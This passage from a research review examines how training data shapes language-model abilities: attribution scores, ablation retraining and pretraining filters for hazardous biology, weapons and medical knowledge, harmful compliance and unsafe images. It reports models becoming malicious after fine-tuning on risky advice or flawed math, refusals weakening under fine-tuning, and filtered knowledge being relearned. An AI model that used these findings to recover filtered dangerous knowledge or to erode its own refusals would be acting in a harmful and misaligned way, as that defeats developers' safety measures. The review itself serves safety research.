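The researchers then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the model again. Malicious behaviour fell most when they chose the examples using the concept-based scores. On three of the four datasets, those scores correlated at only about 0.4 with ordinary influence scores, so the choice of what to measure greatly changed the ranking.

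They also tested a shortcut that was about 20 times faster. It ignores gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept direction. This works well for cleaning a dataset, but it is a biased way to investigate where a capability came from. Examples of a prohibited category will activate the direction for that category, so they will rank first even if the model never needed them. Indirect sources may not activate it at all. One of the datasets consisted partly of math problems with mistakes in the solutions, which also made models more malicious. The shortcut sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in that dataset, presumably because incorrect arithmetic doesn't resemble openly malicious text.

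### Influential examples that can be deleted without effect

Removing an example with a high score should weaken the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* while fine-tuning four language models, mostly on the models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. In one high-scoring training example, the prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply is that a fictional character doesn't have one.

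Deleting the high-scoring examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But rewriting their answers while keeping the questions changed the models' behaviour a lot, and more than rewriting the answers to random questions did.

They found a similar contrast for refusals of harmful requests. On one safety test, a model scored 0.84 after normal fine-tuning and 0.83 after fine-tuning without the examples that most supported refusal. When the researchers rewrote the answers in those examples to encourage the opposite behaviour, the score fell to 0.42, compared with 0.63 when they rewrote random examples. On another test, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones.

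These results support using attribution scores to change a model, but mostly count against using them to find where an ability came from. A rewritten answer is new training data, so its effect shows that the model is easy to steer with that question, not that the original answer taught it anything. Deleting examples does test where the ability came from, and the deletions had little effect.

These results seem to conflict with Dai and colleagues', perhaps because the experiments scored different kinds of data. Dai and colleagues trained models from scratch, so the data they scored included every relevant example, whereas Luo and colleagues scored only the fine-tuning data of models that had already learned a great deal. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, similarly found that removing top-scoring fine-tuning examples was mostly no better than removing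 random ones. They suspect that the model had learned many of the behaviours before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. If so, the examples that taught the model those behaviours were not in the data they scored.

### When methods disagree

Researchers can tell which attribution method is better when they already know which examples caused a behavior. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to select half of the mixture for removal.

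| Method | Share of the risky examples it selected | Malicious answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of the model's internal activity) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

When nothing was removed, 18.7 per cent of the answers were malicious. The language model did best because anyone who reads risky financial advice can recognize it. Its advantage would probably shrink if the source's relevance were much harder to see, as with the sentence about the boy's knee.

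In most disputes nobody knows the source, and the methods can give very different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families on 35 fine-tuned language models. The families were based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity as measured by a separate model, and shared words. For random pairs of training examples, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which example another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

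Predictions from one method to another were consistently more than 75 per cent accurate only within the same family. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65 per cent only when one method used shared words and the other used text similarity. Even between two gradient methods, one of which also accounted for curvature, predictions were right just 56 per cent of the time on a general set of instructions. The full rankings from gradient methods and text-similarity methods were almost uncorrelated.

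The methods measure different things, so low agreement between them doesn't mean that all but one are wrong. But only the gradient methods are designed to answer the counterfactual question, and readers can't tell whether one of those was used if a report says only that "attribution analysis" identified certain examples.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. A rights holder could pick a method based on shared words, which will tend to rank the disputed work highly if the output resembles it. A developer could pick a gradient method and report that each of 500 near-identical works had almost no influence. Each side could also choose the output, cutoff and sample that favor its claim. A court or auditor could limit this by requiring the parties to agree on all these choices before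 anyone calculates a score, and by first testing the method on examples deliberately planted in similar data.

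## What does retraining without the examples show?

In ablation retraining, a researcher removes the suspect examples, trains a new model from scratch on the rest, and compares it with a model trained on everything. This measures the effect of removing the examples, which attribution scores only estimate. A well-designed ablation is therefore the best evidence of whether a model needed direct examples, though a poorly designed one can wrongly suggest either that it did or that it didn't.

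### Designing the comparison

Ideally, the two models differ only in the removed data. Dai and colleagues came close to this in their study of grammar. They started each retrained model from the same random weights as its full-data counterpart and trained it on the remaining sentences in the same order, with the same settings. They tested both models after the same number of passes over the data.

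The researchers repeated this comparison with five sets of starting weights, and each time, removing the indirect evidence did more harm than removing random sentences. If both removals were equally harmful, all five comparisons would come out this way by chance one time in 32. With three sets of weights, the chance would be one in eight.

Results can vary even when retraining starts from the same checkpoint. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained OLMo 2 models this way on unchanged data and got different results each time, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors. On three multiple-choice tests, the reruns correctly answered only 78 to 90 per cent of the questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly. Anyone who compared an ablated model with the original instead of with these reruns would blame the missing data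 for losses due to chance.

Removing data also leaves the new model with less training data. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) solved this by repeating other sentences until every model trained on the same number of tokens. Another solution is a random-removal control like the one Dai and colleagues used, in which a model is trained with an equal amount of comparable text removed at random.

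The researcher should choose the test questions before retraining and keep them separate from any used to decide what to remove. Otherwise, the researcher could easily pick questions on which the models happen to differ. Some questions should cover things the removal should not affect. Nadkarni and colleagues tracked facts they had not targeted. Accuracy on those facts barely changed, so the removal had not simply made the model worse at everything.

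### An example with Persian facts

Oji, Braun and colleagues combined several of these precautions in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). They took a small language model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. To test whether it could answer questions in Persian about facts it had learned only in English, they removed text about 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, from the Persian data.

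The model had to choose the right answer from five options. In the hard version of the test, the wrong options resembled the right one. For example, if the question asked where an Iranian was born, the wrong options were other Iranian cities. In the easy version, the wrong options were picked at random from the answers to other questions of the same kind.

| Persian training data | Text removed | Accuracy, hard test | Accuracy, easy test |
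|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Without random sentences that named neither | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| No Persian training | All | 26.0% | 31.4% |

On the hard test, the model with no Persian training scored 26.0 per cent, which is a more realistic floor than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Training on the full Persian data added 20.6 points. Removing the sentences that named both the subject and the answer cut that gain by about a third, and removing every sentence that named the subject cut it by about two-thirds. Removing a similar amount of random text had no noticeable effect, so simply having less text doesn't explain the drop.

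A full drop, here to about 26 per cent, would show that the model needed the removed text, given the rest of its training data, but not necessarily that it needed direct examples. Most sentences about Einstein don't say where he died, but some may contain hints, such as where he worked. A removal broad enough to eliminate an ability may therefore also take out the information the model could have recombined. To tell whether the model needed direct examples or was recombining other information, the researcher can compare a narrow removal with a broad one, as Oji and colleagues did.

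If accuracy drops only partly after retraining, the lost part of the ability depended on the removed text, and the rest could be learned without it. If accuracy doesn't drop, a model could have acquired the ability without those examples, provided the removal and the test were sound. The original model may still have learned from them.

Oji and colleagues also tried replacing the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that named the subject but gave no relevant facts. Accuracy on the hard test fell further, to 28.0 per cent. They suggest that the repetitive neutral sentences may have harmed the model, so replacement text needs to be chosen as carefully as the text to be removed.

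### Why an ability can survive the removal

The filter may have missed some examples. A text might name Einstein in one sentence and in the next state that "he" died in Princeton. A search for sentences with both names would leave that passage in place, and Oji and colleagues suspect that this happened. They looked at facts that the model got wrong in English and therefore probably hadn't carried over. After the narrow removal, it still got 30.1 per cent of these right in Persian on the hard test. After the broad removal it got 24.4 per cent, about the same as the model with no Persian training. (Near-copies had caused the same problem when Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages that their models could complete.)

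The remaining data may also contain the same information in another form. Here, the model had already trained on a lot of unfiltered English text. After the broad removal, it got 39.9 per cent of the facts right in Persian if it knew them in English, and 24.4 per cent if it didn't. The model with no Persian training showed hardly any such gap, so the difference isn't just that some facts are easier.

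The model carried over a larger share of the facts about subjects that appeared more often in English. Subjects connected with Iran or Persian culture appeared a median of about 280 times in the English data, compared with 196,000 for other subjects. The model carried over 25.0 per cent of the facts it knew in English about the Persian subjects and 41.5 per cent of those about the others. A developer who filters a topic in only one language may therefore leave much of the information available, especially if the topic is well known.

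The test may also be too easy. If only one of the five options is an Iranian city, a model can guess an Iranian poet's birthplace without knowing anything about the poet. On the easy test, the model seemed to carry over 55.2 per cent of the facts about Persian subjects, more than twice as many as on the hard test. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge could also hide a loss if most of the wrong answers were easy to rule out. A test can also be too hard. If even the full-data model fails it, the test can't show whether removing the examples made a difference.

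### When either of two sources would have been enough

Suppose a model can give a set of dangerous instructions. Its training data include forum posts that state the instructions outright and textbooks from which the model could work them out. A researcher trains four versions of the model and measures how often each gives correct instructions (the numbers are invented).

| Training data | Correct instructions |
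|---|---|
| Posts and textbooks | 80% |
| Posts only | 80% |
| Textbooks only | 80% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing only the posts has no effect, and neither does removing only the textbooks, but removing both eliminates nearly all of the ability. The ability is overdetermined, meaning that either source would have been enough to produce it. Considered separately, the first two experiments would therefore seem to show that neither source mattered.

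This case is harder than that of the 500 pictures of children in glasses, where removing the whole prohibited category shows the pictures' combined effect. Here the posts are the whole prohibited category, and even perfect filtering would leave the textbooks in because they are permitted. The developer could truthfully say that the model didn't need the posts, but the model may still have learned from them, and retraining alone can't show which source the original model used. Training all four versions does show that either source is enough on its own.

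### Learning grammar without the examples

Misra and Mahowald ran a similar experiment with a rare English pattern, "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a collection of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained models with and without these examples, then tested whether each model preferred a new, correct phrase to four corrupted versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days". A model that guessed would prefer the correct phrase to all four about 6 per cent of the time.

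Models trained on everything were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for models trained without the examples. The models therefore lost roughly a third of their ability above chance.

Next, Misra and Mahowald removed related, more common phrases that might have helped, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time". This substantially lowered the models' scores for the correct phrases when the original examples were also missing, but made much less difference when those examples were still there. The amount of text removed doesn't explain this, because a control that lost an even larger amount of random text did better than the models that lost the related phrases. The results look like partial overdetermination, in which the common phrases matter most when the model has no direct examples.

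The researchers also tested whether missed examples could explain the result. In a final sample checked by hand, their search had found 17 of the 18 examples, and the one it missed contained a typing error. They replaced 300 of the examples with an ungrammatical pattern and left the others in place. This made almost no difference to how well models did on either pattern, so a similar number of missed examples probably had little effect.

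In a further test, the researchers replaced all the examples with phrases like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these phrases got only 37 per cent of the questions about the artificial pattern right. Models did better on the real pattern after training on no examples of it than on the artificial one after training on more than 2,000, which is strong evidence that they were using what they had learned from related English phrases.

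Patil and colleagues filtered examples of 15 grammatical patterns out of the training data, which did little harm to the models' performance on those patterns. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) attributes this to generalization from indirect evidence. But Dai and colleagues point out that some of the filters removed a pattern only when it occurred with words from the test. The models in those cases still trained on the same pattern with other words, so their success shows that they could apply a familiar pattern to new words, not that they learned it from different patterns.

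Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found much weaker generalization. They added sentences about invented words, each up to 100 times, to 16 million words of Wikipedia text, rather than removing examples. They then tested seven grammatical patterns, such as whether a model preferred "Wug has devoted herself" to "Wug has devoted himself".

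| Added sentences | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the correct test sentence | "Wug has devoted herself" | Accuracy generally rose with repetition |
| Same structure, other words | "Wug is painting herself" | Slower, steady gains in four of the seven patterns |
| Different structure | "Wug judges her work" | Little or no gain in most patterns |

Oba and colleagues count only the identical sentence as direct evidence. This report also counts the second kind as direct exposure, because a filter for sentences in which "wug" agrees with "herself" would remove it too. On three patterns, the models failed to learn even from those examples. This suggests that they had trouble learning about a new word from a few sentences, whether or not recombination was involved.

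The choice of invented words also mattered. Oba and colleagues used artificial tags that did not indicate a word's grammar. When they tried pronounceable words with an ordinary plural "s" on three of the patterns, models got 81 to 91 per cent right without any added sentences, compared with 47 to 62 per cent for the tags. Both results fit the experiments with coloured shapes: models can often fill in a missing combination of familiar parts, but do badly when one part is nearly unknown.

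### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues' models had 67 million weights, and training 270 of them took about 5,700 hours of processor time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, one training run takes 31 million processor-hours and costs about $60 million. Five runs each for the full data, the ablation and the random control would cost over $900 million.

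Smaller models would make this affordable if the data affected them in the same way as large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of various sizes on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Ranking the datasets by loss gave much the same order for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, and the smaller models used 175 times less computation. This often held even when the small models did no better than guessing, because their losses still changed with the data. If the same saving applied to the invented model, the 15 runs would cost about $5 million.

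That is a big extrapolation from a model with 760 million weights. Agreement was also weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million weights, on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. Even the 57-million-weight models were less reliable on individual SQuAD questions than on average. The ten datasets differed in their sources or in how the researchers had selected the text, a much larger change than removing one example in 5,000. A high correlation means that the same data tend to help both models, but the models could still keep different shares of an ability after examples are removed.

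Training settings can also change the result of an ablation. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that slight changes in the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, can make comparisons of datasets in small training runs inconsistent. It recommends very small learning rates for such tests. An investigator could also repeat the ablation at several learning rates to check whether the conclusion holds.

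Retraining a small model without the direct examples probably gives stronger evidence when the ability survives than when it disappears. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts from scattered hints, so if a small model can recombine what remains, a larger one trained on the same data probably can too. If the small model loses the ability, the larger one might still have worked it out, so ablations on small models may exaggerate how much a large model needed its direct examples.

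### Replaying part of training

A developer that kept checkpoints can repeat a short stretch of the large model's training with different data, starting from a checkpoint saved before that stretch. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints predict what it will have memorized by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models do.

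Nadkarni and colleagues used replay on OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights to study facts such as Paris being the capital of France. For each model, they chose facts that it first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right later. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and replaced certain documents in the next stretch of data with unrelated ones, nearly always of the same length. They then repeated 500 training steps for the smaller model or 150 for the larger one, running each version five times.

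Replacing every document that named both items in a fact, such as Paris and France, affected between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of the documents. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either item stopped the learning completely, but affected 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. As with the sentences about Einstein, such a broad removal takes away both direct statements and hints.

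A document that named both also didn't necessarily state the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 read a sample of these documents, and it judged that only some contained enough information to answer the question. For harder science questions, they instead replaced the 1,000 documents that a keyword search ranked most similar to each question. On one test, this cut the smaller model's accuracy from 90 to 48 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent baseline.

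They also tried the reverse, moving documents that named both from the next stretch into the one they replayed. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. Together with the removals, this is good evidence that such documents help a model learn a fact, though it can sometimes learn the fact in that stretch without them.

Replay is limited because the checkpoint already contains whatever the model learned from earlier data. In Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment, documents from before the checkpoint may have supplied much of what the models needed, so the surviving accuracy does not measure recombination. If suspect examples are spread evenly through training and a developer replays only the last tenth, the model will already have trained on 90 per cent of them, and finding no drop would be very weak evidence that it did not need them.

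It also matters which stretch of training the developer replays, because, as Biderman and colleagues note, later data have more influence on the finished model. Replay works best when all the suspect examples entered in one late stage, such as fine-tuning. The developer can then restart from the last checkpoint before that stage and repeat the whole stage without those examples.

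## What happens when dangerous knowledge is filtered out?

Few developers would retrain a large model several times just to trace one ability, but safety researchers have, for other reasons, removed text about a dangerous subject, trained a model on the rest and tested what it still knows. If they also train a model on the unfiltered data, comparing the two is an ablation of the whole prohibited category, and the usual rules for a sound comparison apply. So far, these experiments suggest that models learn specific dangerous knowledge mostly from direct exposure, while dispositions, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests, seem to depend on it much less.

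### Models without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know ordinary science but not the biology most relevant to weapons. They tested for a proxy concept, a harmless category that stands in for real weapons knowledge. Their proxy was the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about subjects close to weapons work.

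The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which came to about 8 per cent of the main training data. In tests, the list caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only about half of the documents it flagged were on target. In the simplest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document. In other versions, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it labelled harmless. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, so the models trained on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text.

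The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt listed four possible answers. In the completion test, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either test.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
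|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they lost between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's margin above 25 per cent. Their average on four general tests barely changed. Four separately trained models gave very similar results, so chance in training probably doesn't explain them.

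The models in the table did about equally badly whether or not the classifier had put documents back, so the ordinary biology that the keyword list caught by mistake probably contributed little. But this is only a rough comparison of broad and narrow removal. The researchers had set the classifier to be cautious, so even the narrower filter probably removed some permitted text on nearby subjects.

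The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They could still understand text about the subject and mainly lacked the facts.

### A smaller effect, and a finer filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of models trained on equal numbers of examples, one with the documents a classifier had flagged and one without them. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (both ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that, and filtering removed a third of the difference. Tests of other abilities showed no significant drop.

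The filter may have missed many direct examples, so the result doesn't show that recombination accounts for the other two-thirds. One of the team's classifiers, which used a larger language model, did best on a test set of synthetic documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who reports only a classifier's accuracy on such a test set hasn't shown how much direct exposure remained.

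Some prohibited text is also hard to remove because it sits inside permitted documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead filters individual tokens. The milder version leaves flagged tokens in place as context but does not train the model to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a placeholder.

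They filtered out medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave the rest of biology intact. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match one trained with strict token filtering. Models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in more distant subjects.

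Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the filter's labels at random, which left more medical tokens in the data. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. If the models had been piecing together medical knowledge from permitted text, a few extra medical tokens should have made little difference. This is fairly strong evidence that models learn such knowledge directly, and that they can learn a good deal of it from the text a filter misses.

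### Guessing, remembering and reasoning

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored 34 to 37 per cent on multiple choice. They might have worked out some answers from the biology left in their training data. A simpler explanation is that some questions are easy to guess, since always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio test.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. They dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly, and the multiple-choice scores in the table come from the remaining 868. Judging by the reported accuracies, the three models would still get 27 to 34 per cent of those right from the options alone. The filtered models did only slightly better, so guesswork may explain most of their margin above 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, because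 the three models may have used their own knowledge of biology to pick out plausible options. Chen and colleagues report no such correction for their WMDP scores.

Filtering might also have removed practice with multiple-choice tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the blocked terms. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

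A more serious objection is that WMDP-Bio mostly tests knowledge of facts. A model that lacks those facts might still derive a dangerous method from first principles if it could reason at length, and neither the multiple-choice test nor the completion test would detect that ability.

Free-form answers are a partial check on multiple-choice results. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models common health questions and had another language model grade the replies. Token filtering made the answers roughly ten to twenty times worse on correctness, while document filtering did less damage. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models clearly did not retain medical knowledge that only the multiple-choice format had missed.

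But a model with 1.8 billion weights can't reason very far about anything, and O'Brien and colleagues' larger models chose answers without writing out any steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well much stronger models can reason from first principles, which remains in dispute. A better test would include both questions whose answers follow from permitted textbooks and questions that only an experiment could settle, and let strong filtered and unfiltered models reason at length about both. If the filtered model matched the unfiltered one only on the first kind, it would be deriving answers rather than recalling them.

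### What other proteins teach a model about viruses

Biology models allow a more direct estimate of how much permitted data can contribute. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden ones. Developers already filter the training data for biology models. For example, the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins, and the data for the DNA model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. However, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

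In October 2026, researchers published a study that trained both kinds of model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and four exclusion sets, each containing the one before:

1. proteins from viruses that infect humans
2. proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote
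3. all viral proteins
4. all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms

Filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins, and the gap grew with each increase in model size. They did practically as well on non-viral proteins.

The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. They had each model rank mutations of a protein, then compared that ranking with the one from laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much the average correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest, using the third exclusion set.

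| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (interval 13 to 60) |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (interval 96 to 103) |

The filtered models had no viral proteins to learn from, so the larger ones must have improved on viral mutations by extracting more from other proteins. The 36 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate of transfer from permitted data. It is rough because the third exclusion set leaves in close relatives of viral proteins, and some of these may be similar enough to count as direct exposure under a stricter definition. The figure also covers only the improvement that comes with size, not everything the models could do.

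One family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the largest model's mutation predictions worse. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. The average also doesn't show how much the unfiltered model learned from non-viral proteins, since it may have learned the same things from viral ones.

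In the two largest model sizes, filtering did less damage to predictions of a protein's stability than to predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness, presumably because the physics that holds a protein together is much the same everywhere, whereas fitness depends more on the particular virus. In another comparison, removing only some viral families mostly left performance on the others intact. The models seem to have learned much of their ability to make predictions about viruses separately for each family, which again suggests that it came from direct examples.

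The gap widened because the unfiltered protein models improved faster at viral mutations as they grew, though the filtered ones improved too. Filtering therefore puts larger models further behind their unfiltered twins, but it doesn't make them less capable than smaller filtered models. Rathi and Radford saw a similar trend in medicine and warn that it could eventually reverse if much larger models can learn a capability from the few examples that slip through the filter.

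### Why harmful dispositions survive filtering

Removing harmful text can leave a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on it. They then taught the models to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. After that, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

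| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

A model can learn to comply with harmful requests from harmless ones alone, because answering either takes the same general habit. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe material fails to learn how to respond to it. But training only on the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary information, so the missing harmful text may not explain all of the five-point rise.

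Toxic language is a less clear-cut case. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Direct exposure did matter, since the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, up to 25 per cent of the data. But the added text also gave the models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers used that representation to steer the models away from toxic language, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan text produced less of it than those trained only on clean text.

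O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Toxicity and attempted compliance don't require such knowledge. They tested this explanation on two of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered one was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. It was much easier to persuade with examples in the prompt. These results fit the hypothesis, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed it to explain existing findings, and the models were small.

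Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The models with strict token filtering refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The researchers think these models could recognize medicine by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text lacks this cue because most of its words also occur in harmless text. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

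The labels "knowledge" and "disposition" only approximate the distinction that matters here, which is how far the permitted data determine the output. An insult, like a picture of a child in glasses, combines familiar parts, and many different insults will do, but a drug's correct dose is one particular number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permitted texts narrow the dose to ten equally likely values. A model without direct exposure will then be right one time in ten, however well it reasons. If a procedure needs six such values and the model must guess each independently, it will get them all right once in a million attempts. If permitted texts narrow each value to two, the odds improve to 1 in 64. Some knowledge can therefore survive filtering, as when GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances to other cities.

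An investigator should therefore assess a model's willingness to answer separately from the correctness of its answer. A filtered model that agrees to explain how to make a poison could have learned to agree from harmless conversations. But if its method works and depends on obscure details, direct exposure becomes a much better explanation.

### What relearning speed can reveal

A model that regains a missing capability after very little further training did not necessarily have it all along. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models regained the excluded knowledge much more slowly than models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it. But Maiwald and colleagues found that their filtered protein models recovered with a modest amount of further training.

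Fast recovery may mean that the filter missed direct examples, which left the model with partial knowledge. It may also mean that the model had learned something closely related from permitted data, as when descriptions of the chatbot Axolotl made it easier for GPT-4o to learn the chatbot's habit. A third possibility is that the subject is easy to learn.

Comparisons can help to separate these explanations. Suppose a filtered model needs 100 examples to learn a harmless proxy subject, and a similar model needs 1,000 to learn an invented subject of equal difficulty. The filtered model clearly has a head start. The researcher then trains another model after a much more thorough search for direct examples, leaving related permitted text in place. If this model needs 110 examples, leftover exposure explains little of the head start, and related knowledge probably explains most of it. If it needs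 900, the first filter had missed a lot. (These numbers are also invented.)

Signals inside a filtered model are equally ambiguous. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's internal activity still carried information relevant to the viruses its developers had excluded from training. Some viral sequences may have slipped through the filter, but general patterns learned from other organisms could produce the same signal.

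Slow recovery is easier to interpret because it suggests that neither missed examples nor permitted data gave the model much of a head start. But the researcher still has to rule out badly chosen training settings, which can make any model learn slowly.

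## What happens when unsafe images are filtered out?

When developers filter unsafe images out of the training data, image generators produce fewer unsafe images but still produce some. The models may be combining things they learned from permitted images. The experiments make this explanation likely, but they don't fully rule out the simpler one that the filter missed some unsafe images.

### One model, seven datasets

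For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same text-to-image model on seven datasets. They began with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled each picture safe or unsafe under nine categories, such as nudity, violence and hate. It flagged 96,000 as unsafe, or 1.2 per cent. The researchers made the other datasets by removing the flagged pictures, duplicating them or drawing smaller samples, and kept the rest of the training the same.

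Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts. LlavaGuard classified the pictures and, as a check, so did three other classifiers. Their counts of unsafe pictures differed by a factor of two, but all four counts were lowest for the model trained without flagged pictures.

| Training pictures | Flagged as unsafe | Contamination rate | Unsafe output |
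|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Among the four large datasets, raising contamination from zero to 1.2 per cent increased unsafe output by about four percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent added less than one point. The whole increase came from prompts that asked for unsafe content. On harmless prompts, about 1 per cent of every model's pictures were unsafe.

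### Does the share matter, or the number?

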